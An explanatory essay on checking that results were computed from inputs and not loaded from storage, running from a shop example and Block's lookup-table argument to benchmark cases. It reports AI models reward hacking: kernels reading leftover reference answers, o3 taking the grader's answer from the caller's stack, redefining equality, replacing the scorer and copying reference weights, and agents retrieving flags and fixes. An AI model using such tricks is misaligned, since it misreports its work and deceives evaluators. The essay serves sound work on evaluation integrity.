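# Requiring computation from source inputs: how to verify that a correct result was computed and not loaded from storage

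## What a correct output leaves unproved

Some rules govern how a result is produced as well as what it is. The organisers of a speed benchmark may require every program to compute its answers from the data they supply, and an auditor may require a company to derive each figure in its accounts from the original receipts. Checking that the result is correct is not enough to enforce such a rule, because a correct answer looks the same whether a program computed it or loaded it from a file.

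Take a shop that keeps its orders in a file, one line per order. The owner asks two programmers for a program that takes a customer's number and returns the total, in euros, that the customer has spent. They deliver these:

```
def total_a(customer):
    return sum(o.amount for o in read("orders.csv")
               if o.customer == customer)

def total_b(customer):
    return {3: 120, 17: 75, 42: 310, 58: 48, 91: 205}[customer]
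```

The first program reads the file and adds up the customer's orders. The second never opens the file. It stores five totals and looks up the one listed for the customer's number. The owner tests both programs on customers 3, 17, 42, 58 and 91, whose totals she has worked out by hand. Both programs return the correct total for all five customers, so she accepts both.

The order file is the *source input*, the data that a rule specifies as the permitted starting point of a computation. A running subtotal in the first program is an *intermediate result*, a value produced on the way from the source inputs to the output. If the first program saved its finished totals to avoid adding them up again, the saved totals would be a *cache*. The five-entry table in the second program is *precomputed state*, anything present before the run that already contains the answer or a large part of it. A cache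 left over from yesterday is precomputed state for today's run. The owner is the *checker*, the person or program that accepts or rejects a result. Her comparison with five reference answers is an *output check* because it covers only the final output.

### Functions and procedures

In mathematics, a function fixes which output belongs to which input, while a procedure is a way of getting from the input to the output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) illustrates the difference with *x* + 1 and (*x* + 2) − 1. Both give the same value for every *x*, so they are the same function to a mathematician who thinks of functions as sets of input-output pairs. They are still different rules, because only the second involves a subtraction. The difference can matter a great deal in practice. All sorting algorithms define the same function, as Mukund (2004) points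 out in his notes on functional programming, but a programmer wants to tell the efficient ones from the inefficient ones.

Checking a square root can confirm its value without showing how it was obtained. The square root of *x* is the non-negative number *y* for which *y*² = *x*. According to Source Academy's online programming textbook, this definition lets us recognise a square root but is almost no help in finding one. One way to find it is to start with a guess *y* and repeatedly replace it with the average of *y* and *x*/*y*. For the root of 2, starting from 1, the guesses are 1, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142. A checker who squares 1.4142 gets very nearly 2 and can be confident of the value, but she can't tell whether it came from three rounds of averaging or from a printed table.

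The shop owner is worse off, since her output check doesn't establish which function the program computes or which procedure it uses. If she asks for customer 60, the second program fails. Suppose its author then extends the table to every customer in the file. The two programs now agree on everything she can ask today, but the second still does no adding. Trying more customers settles which function a program computes, but not how it gets the answer.

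### Four claims that need the computation

If the owner only wants to know what customer 42 has spent, it hardly matters where the correct answer of 310 euros came from. She needs more evidence to conclude that the program will work for customers she has not tried. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, treats this as the difference between memorising and knowing, and measures it as log *N* / *C*, where *N* is the number of independent outputs a system can produce and *C* is the combined length in bits of its program and data. A table with *m* entries of *b* bits each has *N* = *m* and *C* = *mb*, so its score is log₂ *m* / (*mb*), which approaches zero as the table grows. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries, and one up to 100 × 100 has 10,000. The written method for long multiplication stays the same length however long the numbers get, so its score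 rises without limit.

This measure identifies what is wrong with the second shop program, but it doesn't show whether a program computed a particular answer. An adder circuit for fixed-width numbers computes every sum from its inputs, but Choi denies that it knows addition, because a wider adder needs proportionally more gates. Conversely, a program could contain the general method and still return a stored total for customer 42. The measure also depends on the program's length, which a checker can't determine from outputs alone.

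A correct output also doesn't establish claims about speed or cost. The second program is as fast for a customer with three orders as for one with three thousand, because somebody added up the orders before the timing began. The rules of MLPerf Inference, a benchmark of how fast hardware and software run trained machine-learning models, prohibit caching. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) explains that the share of requests a cache can answer varies so much between applications that a benchmark can hardly model it realistically. The rules also prohibit optimisations that exploit knowledge of the benchmark or its data set. The seed of a pseudorandom-number generator fixes the benchmark's traffic in advance, so a submitter could prepare for it in ways that would be useless to a real service, whose traffic is unpredictable. One drawback of the caching ban is that the benchmark gives no credit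 for a cache that would save work on real traffic.

A correct output also doesn't prove that the program will be correct after the data changes. If customer 42 buys a lamp for 40 euros this afternoon, the first program will return 350 tonight, but the second will keep returning 310 until somebody edits it. A check this morning would not have warned the owner, because 310 was still correct then.

Finally, a total can be right even if someone altered a step. If an employee deletes a 20-euro order from customer 17 and adds 20 euros to another of that customer's orders, the total is still 75. An auditor who traces the first program's additions back to the original receipts will find both changes. The second program loads a stored 75, so the auditor has no additions to trace.

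### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block put the problem in its most general form. He described a machine that can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks but has no intelligence. The machine is a counterexample to a view that grew out of the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. On the most careful version of that view, anything with this capacity is intelligent, at least in conversation.

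A person can type only finitely many different strings of sentences in an hour. To build Block's machine, a team of programmers lists every such string that reads as a conversation in which one party replies sensibly, perhaps modelling the replies on what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge then types C, and the machine finds the strings that begin A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue this way for the full hour, replying sensibly to whatever the judge types. Yet the machine, Block writes, "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it prints a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that conversation before the test began.

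Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, and that even a complete account of what a system would do in every situation doesn't determine that process. This goes further than the shop example, where a sixth customer reveals the table. Block's table covers every input possible within the hour, so no test of that length can reveal it.

He considers the objection that recorded replies go out of date, so the machine would fail on a question about the latest events in the Middle East. He answers that the programmers could make the machine imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has had no news for twenty-five years, or could update the recordings from time to time. The first reply is reasonable for a test of intelligence, since a person can be clever and badly informed, but it doesn't help a shop program, because an out-of-date total is wrong.

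The more serious problem is size. Block estimates that an hour's conversation would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible for his argument to work, because he is attacking a claim about what the concept of intelligence means. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts the logical point but asks what a judge in the actual universe is entitled to infer.

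Shieber, a computer scientist, borrows the idea of an interactive proof, in which a verifier questions a prover at random until she is convinced, with a small chance of error that she can calculate. A machine counts as having a general capacity if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. The judge draws *k* sequences at random and passes the machine only if it replies sensibly to more than three quarters of them. The probability that a machine without the capacity passes is then below e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred sequences and about 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand. Passing is therefore good evidence that the machine would reply sensibly to a large share of all possible sequences. To cover that share from memory, it would need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber generously estimates that the accessible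 universe could store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits. At roughly one bit per character of English, a table of that size runs out after about 670 characters, or 140 words, less than a minute of talk. He later lowered the limit to a few seconds, as he reports in *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015).

I find no weak step here for the case Shieber has in mind, a judge who draws unpredictable questions from an enormous space.

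The shop owner, by contrast, used five inputs, and the second programmer knew which five. Shieber describes the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to a line of conversation that the programmers have prepared. The transcript can look very convincing to an outsider but gives no information about what the program can do in general.

Random questions also fail to detect answers relayed live from another source. In another of Block's examples, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves to the other. He looks brilliant and can answer even unexpected moves, because a grandmaster is working out every reply. Shieber's argument rules out the giant table, but the judge still can't tell from it who did the thinking.

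### Reuse, accident and deception

Loading a stored answer is often legitimate, and much of computing would be intolerably slow without it. But the accompanying claim that the answer was computed from the inputs can be false even when the answer is correct.

Honest reuse needs a way to tell whether an old result still fits, and programmers usually rely on hashes for that. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. According to NIST's *hash function*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, one can think of that string as a fingerprint of a file, and an approved function must make it infeasible to find two different inputs with the same hash. *ProofPaths* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents assess students' reasoning, and which files each finished result under the key

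$$K_z = H(\operatorname{encode}(\sigma, z, v_z, d_z, c_z)).$$

Here *H* is the hash function, *z* the stage of the work, σ the scope of access (which institution, course or user), *v* the version of the stage and its output format, *d* the hashes of the inputs, and *c* the settings. If a student changes a submission or a teacher changes the marking scheme, the key changes and the old result no longer matches. The designers state that a transcription from the cache is an earlier output of the model, and they do not assume that a new call would reproduce it.

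Hashes also make *commitments* possible. A party publishes the hash of its program or data and reveals the program or data later. Anyone can then recompute the hash to check whether the program or data changed in between. A matching hash doesn't show where the data came from. The second programmer could publish a hash of his five totals just as easily as the first could publish a hash of his addition program.

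An *unearned pass* is a result that a checker accepts even though the intended work was not done. It need not involve deceit. *PreAct* (2026) describes a system that turns an AI agent's successful run of a computer task into a program for repeating the task. Sometimes an action in such a program is malformed, and the software that receives it ignores it without reporting an error. If the environment is still in the right state from an earlier step, the evaluator passes a program that did nothing. The designers therefore reset the environment before they try a new program, and they keep the program only if it finishes without error and the evaluator passes it. They need both conditions because other programs finish without error but leave the task undone. In one case, a program never saved the contact it was meant to save.

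The remaining case is the *correct but dishonest output*, a correct value presented as the product of a computation that did not take place as claimed. The second programmer delivers one if he knows what the owner wants and presents his table as a program that adds up orders. If he had labelled the table "totals for five customers, as of Monday", it would have been honest reuse. If he had left the table in by mistake after a test, believing that his program read the file, the owner's approval would have been an unearned pass without intent. The code and the five outputs are the same in all three cases, which differ only in what he claimed and what he knew. Evidence of those differences has to come from records outside the output.

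It is harder to establish what an AI system knew or intended. Developers train many of these systems by rewarding high scores, and they call it *reward hacking* when a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, such as returning a stored answer to a problem it was supposed to solve. A checker can reject such a result without knowing whether the system meant to deceive anyone, because the system did not do the required work.

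## How stored results get past a checker

The shop owner's second programmer had to write his table of totals himself, but in most of the known cases from AI benchmarks, the answer was already on the machine or could be downloaded. An output check usually needs a reference answer, which somebody has to produce and store. If the program under test can access that answer, it can return it as its own and pass the check.

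### Leftover memory

A *kernel* is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU) and does one step of a larger calculation, such as multiplying two matrices. KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford, measures how well AI models write kernels. Each task includes a reference program in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and the model must write a kernel that does the same job faster. The evaluation code runs both programs on the same random inputs, checks that their outputs agree within a small tolerance, and times the kernel.

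The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a 2025 update to the benchmark, reports that some kernels passed this check without computing anything. The reference program ran first and wrote its answer into a block of GPU memory. When a program has finished with a block, PyTorch may give it to the next program that requests memory without erasing it first. The block assigned to the kernel's output could therefore still contain the reference answer. If the kernel did nothing, the evaluation code read that answer as the kernel's output.

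Random inputs would have exposed the shop program's table at once, but they did not help here. The reference program computed the correct answer to each new input just before the kernel ran, so the leftover answer always matched the current input.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, encountered the same fault when they used KernelBench to train a model that writes kernels. A kernel that correctly computed only part of its output still passed, because the reference program's leftover answer filled in the rest. They fixed this by running the tested kernel before the reference program. Such a kernel may well be an honest mistake, since a programmer who miscounts and leaves the last few rows unwritten would see the test pass and have no reason to look again.

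In training, an accident like this can become a habit. Baronio and colleagues gave an incorrect kernel a score of 0 and a correct one a score of

$$S = 0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{baseline}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}},$$

where the two *T*s are the running times of the PyTorch program and the kernel. A kernel that does nothing but passes as correct has a tiny running time and therefore a huge score. In their simpler training set-up, the model made 16 attempts at each task, and the training method measured how many standard deviations each attempt's score lay above or below the group's average. If 15 attempts fail and one passes, that one lies almost four standard deviations above the average, whether it passed by good work or by a loophole. Training then makes the model more likely to do the same again. Baronio and colleagues saw this with other tricks: when a model couldn't solve a task honestly, the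 tricks were likely to be the only attempts that earned anything.

The main sign that a kernel does nothing is its speed. The Stanford lab calculates the minimum time needed to multiply two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on NVIDIA's H100 GPU. The multiplication takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, but this can happen during the arithmetic. If a kernel appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds, something is wrong.

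The original KernelBench made this trace hard to see because many of its tasks were small. One task, which replaces every negative number in a block of data with zero, took 0.013 milliseconds. Much of that can be the fixed time it takes to start a kernel, so a kernel that does no work may look only moderately faster than one that does. The lab enlarged the task until it took 6.97 milliseconds.

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels and was tested on KernelBench, had made programs 10 to 100 times faster. Outside analysts could not confirm the gains. The company then admitted, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases. *Kernel Contracts* (2026)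 summarises a later paper by Lange and colleagues, who found kernels with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Some of these kernels contained fixed outputs for particular inputs and failed on other inputs of the same kind. In that paper, the average speed-up over 200 tasks fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times.

### Results saved before the timing starts

A kernel can also compute the right answer once and return a stored copy on later calls. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA benchmark and the tricks that appeared while an AI system was writing kernels for it. Some kernels did the full computation during the correctness check, saved the output in a table inside the program, and returned a copy whenever the timing code called them. They passed the check because the output was correct and they had just computed it from the input. But the measured time was false,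 because timing code calls a kernel dozens of times to get a steady average, and every timed call only copied the saved output.

Lin and colleagues found this trick in 67 of roughly 4,000 submissions (1.6%). They flagged 589 (14.5%) for tricks of all kinds, most often computing at lower precision than the task required. *CANN Bench* (2026), a later benchmark for another family of chips, still lists output caching among the loopholes it must guard against.

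These kernels recognised a repeated input by its address in memory. An address gives the location of the data but not its contents, so a kernel given new numbers at an old address returns the old result. A key made from a hash of the input, as in *ProofPaths*, avoids this mistake. *CUDA-L1* (2025), which describes another AI system for writing kernels, reports kernels that reused results by address from one batch of inputs to the next. The correctness check should have caught all of them, since the correct output had changed, but it missed a few because the old output happened to be within the tolerance of the new one.

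An old output can pass for a new one only if the task's answers hardly depend on its inputs, as was the case for some KernelBench tasks. The Stanford lab reports that the evaluation organisation METR removed 43 tasks from its own version of the benchmark for this and similar reasons. One pattern was to apply the softmax function, which turns *n* numbers into *n* positive numbers that add up to 1, and then take the mean, which is always 1/*n*. A program can return 1/*n* without reading its input and always be right, so no test input can reveal that it skipped the work. It is also hard to call this cheating, because good programmers are expected to spot such simplifications. To fix this, the Stanford lab changed tasks so that their outputs vary with their inputs.

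Results left in memory also affected the timing runs. GPU programmers can record a series of operations once and replay it many times, which avoids the overhead of starting each operation separately. Lin and colleagues describe a kernel that did the real computation during the recording and wrote the correct answer to its output block. The recording was empty because the kernel's work had gone through a channel that the recorder didn't cover. Each replay therefore took almost no time and left the correct answer in the block unchanged. Lin and colleagues class this as an exploit, though a programmer could cause the same fault by forgetting one setting.

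### An answer the grader had already computed

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes a test in which METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast kernel for computing running totals. The grading program computed the correct answer, ran o3's kernel, and compared the two. o3's code searched the data of the functions then running, found the grader's correct answer, and returned it. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish, so the kernel seemed to take almost no time.

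The grader was comparing its own answer with itself. o3's code could find that answer because the grader called the code directly, and a Python function can inspect the data of the function that called it. As with leftover memory, fresh random inputs would not have helped, because the grader computed a correct answer for each one. Unlike inheriting leftover memory, which a kernel can do by accident, writing a search for the grader's answer is deliberate.

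The code left two traces, the impossible speed and a comment in which o3 explained the shortcut. According to the comment, the program would run a real kernel whenever it found no stored answer. A reviewer who ran the program outside the grader would therefore have seen it compute the result.

METR also caught o3 tampering with the check. In one case it redefined "equals" so that any comparison succeeded, and in another it replaced the scoring function with one that always gave full marks. Comparing the output again on a machine o3 had not tampered with would expose both, because the output was never right, but the running totals that o3 took from the grader would pass that comparison too.

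METR measured how often o3 engaged in reward hacking on two sets of tasks. It found reward hacking in 0.7% of HCAST runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, reward hacking was more than 43 times as common, or about 30% of runs or more. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually tried it in every run. METR's main explanation is that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to get around and may have led o3 to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software that connected o3 to its tools was different.

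The two figures also come from different kinds of search. RE-Bench scores have no fixed ceiling, so METR looked for suspiciously high ones and then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating. This turned up many failed attempts to cheat that high scores would not have revealed. HCAST scores cannot exceed 1, and an honest run can score 1 too, so METR had another AI model flag suspicious runs and checked those by hand. Part of the gap may reflect the closer reading of the RE-Bench runs. When METR tried both methods on the RE-Bench runs of an older Claude model, it found five cases in total, only two of which turned up with both methods. METR concluded that it might be missing a significant share of the reward hacking.

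The percentages are for an early version of o3 and are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) tested later frontier models and found that all of them exploited loopholes, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least.

### Copying a finished product

In one of the RE-Bench tasks, the model is given a script that trains a language model and has to make the script run faster. The grading program times the new script and compares the *weights* it produces, the numbers that a model learns in training, with those from the original script. The difference has to stay below a limit, which allows for small rounding errors.

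The original weights are stored on the same machine, so a script can copy them into the output folder, finish very quickly and pass the comparison without doing any training. An exact match suggests copying, since a script that had reorganised the training would usually produce slightly different rounding errors. Running the script on changed training data would show whether it copies, because a copying script would still output the old weights.

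METR used this task to test whether instructions would stop o3 from cheating. It added one of four instructions to the prompt, ran o3 20 times with each, and counted the runs in which o3's first response described a plan to reward hack. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to reward hack in most runs. The fourth instruction presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, and with it o3 planned to reward hack in 14 of the 20 runs.

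Twenty runs are enough to show that the instructions didn't stop the behaviour, but too few to detect a moderate effect. The behaviour occurred in 14 of them, so the true rate could plausibly lie between about 46% and 88%. METR adds that the story about the scientists was rather contrived, so o3 may have recognised it as a test, and that a model might act differently if it believed the stakes were real.

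Misunderstanding what the user wanted doesn't seem to explain the result either. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its reward-hacking plans matched the user's intentions, and o3 answered no every time. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably defended what it had done.

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small replication of the training-script result. An AI judge classed all ten of o3's runs as reward hacking. The logs contain the phrase "a hack" and a plan to find the reference weights and copy them quickly. Humans did not check the judge's verdicts on a large scale, so the replication is weaker evidence than METR's own review, but the logged plan is hard to interpret as anything other than reward hacking.

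Sometimes the finished product is on a public website. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an AI agent a small base language model, such as Qwen3-4B-Base, and asks the agent to train it to score as high as possible on a benchmark. The agent puts its best model in a folder for scoring. But the developers of Qwen3-4B-Base have also published Qwen3-4B, a version they already trained to follow instructions. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that some agents downloaded a ready-trained model like this. A script that only measures the submitted model's performance doesn't show who trained it. However, the download leaves a line in the agent's command log, and a reviewer can compare the submitted weights with the public ones.

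*BAITBENCH* also points out that several rules in PostTrainBench's instructions are oddly specific, and suggests that the designers may have added them after early experiments went wrong.

A rule that results be computed from source inputs forbids copying another program's results, but it allows running that program. Baronio and colleagues found that a smaller model they tried often called the PyTorch reference program instead of writing a working kernel, or wrote a faulty kernel that switched to the reference program when it failed. The outputs were correct, and the machine computed them from the inputs on every run, so the rule would accept these submissions. The benchmark also needed a rule that the model write the computation itself, which Baronio and colleagues enforced by giving no reward for code that contained PyTorch's ready-made operations.

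### Answers left in the environment

An agent that can run commands and search the internet may find an answer that the checker's designers didn't know was there. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported such cases for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI evaluation centre. They call this *solution contamination*, meaning that the model gets information that reveals the solution and that it wouldn't have in the real situation the test is meant to imitate.

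Cybench, one of CAISI's tests, consists of hacking puzzles from past competitions. Each puzzle hides a secret string, the flag, inside a vulnerable system, and a competitor submits the flag to prove that the break-in worked. Flags are hard to guess. All 14 models in CAISI's comparison tried to guess one on at least one puzzle, and none ever succeeded. However, an agent can pass the check without breaking in if it finds a copy of the flag. CAISI discovered that someone had accidentally left a flag in a configuration file that the agents could open, and that agents had found it. Competitors had also published walkthroughs of many of the puzzles after the contests. GPT-5 solved puzzles three times, and o3 once, by finding the answer online.

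In SWE-bench Verified, agents must repair real faults in open-source software. Its developers repaired the same faults long ago, so the solution exists in every later version of the code. It may also exist in the project's version history, a record of all changes that is usually stored with the code. A copied repair passes the benchmark's tests because it works. CAISI had left internet access on so that agents could install packages. In two of its 498 runs, o3 used that access to read a newer version of the code and solved the task with what it found. Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes in the version history, but CAISI found no run in which it viewed the repair for the fault it was working on.

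CAISI reports that models succeeded by looking up newer code in 0.1% of runs, averaged over five models. All of these cases came from o3, which did this in two of its 498 runs (0.4%). o4-mini passed five of the 498 tasks by removing checks from the code or by adding special handling for the test cases, which is similar to the shop program's table. The highest figure in CAISI's results, 4.8%, comes from a security test in which models crashed a server by overloading it instead of exploiting the intended flaw, so it doesn't involve stored answers.

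All these figures are lower bounds, because CAISI could only count what it detected. There were too many transcripts (logs of everything an agent wrote and ran) for people to read them all. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that several AI reviewers, given the official solution, scored each transcript, and CAISI's staff then confirmed the successful cases. Attempts were much more common than successes. Some models edited the tests, but this failed because the grading system restored the original tests before running them.

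CAISI's *Background* treats a solution as cheating if it goes against the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. An agent that opens a configuration file while exploring a system may be doing what a competent hacker would, but its score still doesn't count.

A leak can also show up in the scores before anyone reads a transcript. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a model that the AI company Poolside was training. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a related benchmark, jumped by 20% over a weekend to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the public ranking, ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks had not jumped. The copies of the software used for the tests still contained the full version history, and the model had learned to look up the repairs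 there. After the team fixed this, it found further tricks.

CAISI reports that Scale AI, another evaluator, caught models looking up answers on Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks. When Scale AI blocked the site, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

Caches are easy to overlook because programs create them automatically. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026 by the programming tools company Cursor, describes a way to produce training tasks in bulk. An agent deletes a feature from working software, the model in training has to write it again, and the software's existing tests check whether the new version works. In one task, a cache remained after the deletion. It held findings about the code from a type checker, a tool that looks for mismatched kinds of data in a program. The model worked out the cache's file format and recovered the signature of a deleted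 function, meaning its name and the kinds of data it takes and returns. In another task, the model reconstructed a missing programming interface from compiled Java code, the machine-readable form that remains when the original text is gone.

Neither find was a complete answer. A signature shows how other code calls a function but not how the function works, so the model still had to write that part. The tests could not detect the recovered signatures, because a function runs the same way whether the model recovered its signature or inferred it from the surrounding code. Cursor found both cases with AI tools that monitored the training. It has since audited finished benchmark runs, and reports that in 63% of one model's successful solutions on SWE-Bench Pro, the model had retrieved the fix.

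Cursor treats the type-checker case as reward hacking because the task was to rebuild the feature without its old code. If a programmer had lost a file by accident, using the same cache to recover it would be acceptable.

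## Deciding whether the rule is needed, and writing it

Many results need no rule about where they came from, because they can be checked directly. Suppose a mathematician pays someone for the factors of 8,051. If she multiplies 83 by 97 and gets 8,051, she has what she paid for, whether the seller worked the factors out or found them in a table. A computer can likewise check a formal proof step by step. If every step follows, the theorem is true, even if the proof was copied.

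Now suppose the seller offers the factors as evidence that he owns a fast factoring program. He could have chosen 83 and 97 first and multiplied them, which takes no factoring. The factors are still correct, but they are no evidence that he owns such a program.

A checker can decide whether she needs the rule by imagining that she later learns the answer was copied. If she would still believe everything she had concluded from it, an output check is enough. She needs the rule if she would have to withdraw any conclusion, because that conclusion depended on where the answer came from. Conclusions about speed, cost and performance on new inputs depend on this, as the shop's table of five totals showed. So do conclusions about whether a required method was followed. If a tax office requires companies to value their stock by a certain formula, a company that copies last year's figure has broken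 the requirement, even if the formula would have given the same figure.

Independence is easier to overlook. Suppose two accountants each get one total in a hundred wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will get the same total wrong only once in 10,000, so their agreement is strong evidence that the total is right. If one copies from the other, they always agree, and the shared total is wrong one time in a hundred.

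A checker who cares only whether a result is correct may still need the rule if nobody can check correctness directly. For example, a driver can quickly measure a proposed route through forty towns but can't quickly confirm that no shorter route exists. The best evidence that the route is the shortest may then be that a sound procedure actually ran.

### How stored answers ended a database benchmark

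The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry body that defines database benchmarks, had to settle this question in the late 1990s. Its benchmark TPC-D measured how fast a database could answer managers' questions about a company's records. It had 17 fixed queries, each demanding for the most powerful systems of 1995.

Because everyone knew the queries, database makers could prepare for them. In *TPC Benchmark Status* (1999), Shanley, who was the TPC's chief operating officer, describes structures that held "pre-computed or nearly pre-computed answers" and let a database respond almost instantly.

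The main technique was the *materialized view*, a stored table of results that the database keeps up to date. In the shop, this table would hold one total per customer. When customer 42 buys the lamp, the database changes that customer's total from 310 to 350. When somebody asks for the total, the database automatically reads it from the table instead of reading the orders, so the person asking need not know that the table exists. This is much better than the shop program with five typed-in totals because the answers stay correct when the data changes.

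The effect on the scores was out of proportion. TPC-D's score for a single user was inversely proportional to the geometric mean of 19 times, those of the 17 queries and two updates:

$$\text{score} \propto \frac{1}{(t_1 t_2 \cdots t_{19})^{1/19}}.$$

If one query drops from 1,000 seconds to one second, the score rises by a factor of 1000^(1/19), or 44%. If five queries do, it rises more than sixfold. If the score were based on total time, and all 19 tasks initially took equally long, the first improvement would raise it by less than 6%.

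ESJ's *Materialized Views Bring Queries to New Heights*, a trade-press report from late 1999, presents materialized views as a real advance that also stopped TPC-D from being a meaningful measure. A Microsoft product manager told the magazine that work that used to take hours now took seconds. Mike Schiff, an analyst, said materialized views greatly help a company that knows its queries in advance, but don't help if it guesses them wrong.

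The TPC came to a similar view in February 1999, when its council decided that TPC-D was a single benchmark representing two kinds of business. Some companies run the same reports every week and can prepare for them, while others ask new questions they haven't prepared for. The members voted by mail, with the required two-thirds majority, to replace TPC-D with two benchmarks. TPC-H represents unforeseen questions and forbids structures that compute the answers while the database is loading, while TPC-R represents routine reports and allows those structures.

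The two benchmarks used the same database and calculated the score in the same way. But the TPC gave the scores different names, QphH and QphR, and Shanley warned readers not to compare them. Even under TPC-R, a vendor could split a table into parts for faster access only if the split didn't rely on knowing what data the columns contained.

The TPC banned stored answers in one benchmark and allowed them, under a separate label, in the other. A vendor with a good materialized view could still publish a fast result, and buyers could tell from the score's name which kind of result it was. Adding such a category is often better than a ban alone, because it removes most of the reason to hide a stored answer.

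But a separate category only works if people enter it. Nambiar and Poess report in *The Making of TPC-DS* that TPC-R never attracted notable attention and that the TPC withdrew it in January 2006. By then, TPC-H and its predecessor had more than 200 published results. They don't explain the difference, but a plausible reason is that a vendor gains little from winning on a benchmark that few others use.

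TPC-H's ban stopped engineers from storing answers in advance, but its queries were also public, so they could still tune a database's planning software to those queries.

The TPC's next design, TPC-DS, put both kinds of work into one benchmark. It models a retailer that sells through shops, a website and a catalogue. Vendors may build elaborate stored structures for the catalogue data but only basic ones for the shop and website data, so every entrant has to do both kinds of work, including the less popular one.

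### MLPerf's ban on caching

The organisers of MLPerf Inference banned stored results from the start, writing in draft rules from April 2019 that "Caching of any queries, any query parameters, or any intermediate results is prohibited" (MLPerf, 2019). A query is a request to run the model on one or more inputs, such as pictures. A system may not keep its answer to a picture, or a half-finished calculation, for later use. The draft also forbids merging identical queries, so two copies of a picture waiting in the same queue require two runs of the model.

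The benchmark needs this rule because many of its queries are repeats. It draws them at random from a fixed collection and puts each one back after drawing it. One of its tests sends 270,336 pictures. Even if these included all 50,000 pictures in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection, at least 81% of the queries would repeat an earlier one. A system that answered repeats instantly from memory would appear more than five times as fast as it is. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* notes that large systems could easily hold the entire data sets in memory.

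The paper gives simplicity as the main reason for the ban and acknowledges that real services do cache. For example, "I love you" is among the most frequent requests to Google Translate, which doesn't translate it from scratch each time. The paper also justifies the ban as a way to represent realistic deployments. These statements seem to conflict, but they are compatible because real users repeat one another, while MLPerf repeats inputs because it draws hundreds of thousands of times from a small collection. How often its inputs repeat is unrelated to how often a buyer's own customers would ask the same thing.

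MLPerf also had to decide which work to leave out of the measured time. The clock starts only after the system signals that it is ready. Before then, the system may load the inputs into memory and convert them into a form that suits the hardware. The organisers saw no neutral way to time this step, because a device with a built-in camera can receive pictures in an ideal format, while a web service has to unpack whatever people upload.

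Without limits on untimed preparation, a program could classify a picture before timing began and write the answer in a corner of the image. The 2019 draft therefore allowed only preparation that treats every input alike and is on an approved list: resizing, padding, reordering the colour channels, one consistent crop, standard rescaling of the values and changes of number format. The organisers added "don't be creative" beside the entry on padding. Any other preparation counted towards the time.

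*MLPerf Inference Benchmark* describes a benchmark that bans caching, but its list of untimed steps also includes "cache warmup". This presumably refers to the processor's small, fast memory, which holds recently used data and code. An engineer would understand that the ban doesn't apply to this memory, but a rule that bans "caching" without defining it also covers the caching that every modern processor does.

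By 2026, language model workloads had made a general ban hard to defend. A language model processes a prompt in small pieces called tokens and stores some numbers for each one, which it needs to write the reply. If another prompt begins with the same tokens, the system can reuse those numbers, a technique called *prefix caching*. The 2019 ban would cover this, since the numbers are intermediate results kept from one query to the next.

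AI agents depend on cache reuse because an agent typically sends its whole history again with every request. NVIDIA (2026) reports how this history grows in the workloads of MLPerf Endpoints, a newer benchmark from MLCommons, the consortium behind MLPerf. The median rises from about 30,000 tokens at the agent's first response to roughly 200,000 by the 300th. Without reuse, the system would process nearly all of those 200,000 tokens again to add a short reply. Xu (2026), who helped build one of the workloads, calls cache reuse "the core optimization" in *Workato co-builds the first MLPerf Enterprise Agentic Inference Benchmark*. NVIDIA's own entries used prefix caching.

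An organisation that began by forbidding reuse now also runs a benchmark that measures how well systems do it. The benchmark can be consistent with the original ban, because a prefix cache holds a processed version of the question and the model still has to write every reply. In the Endpoints runs, a checker also compares the actions the model requests with reference values.

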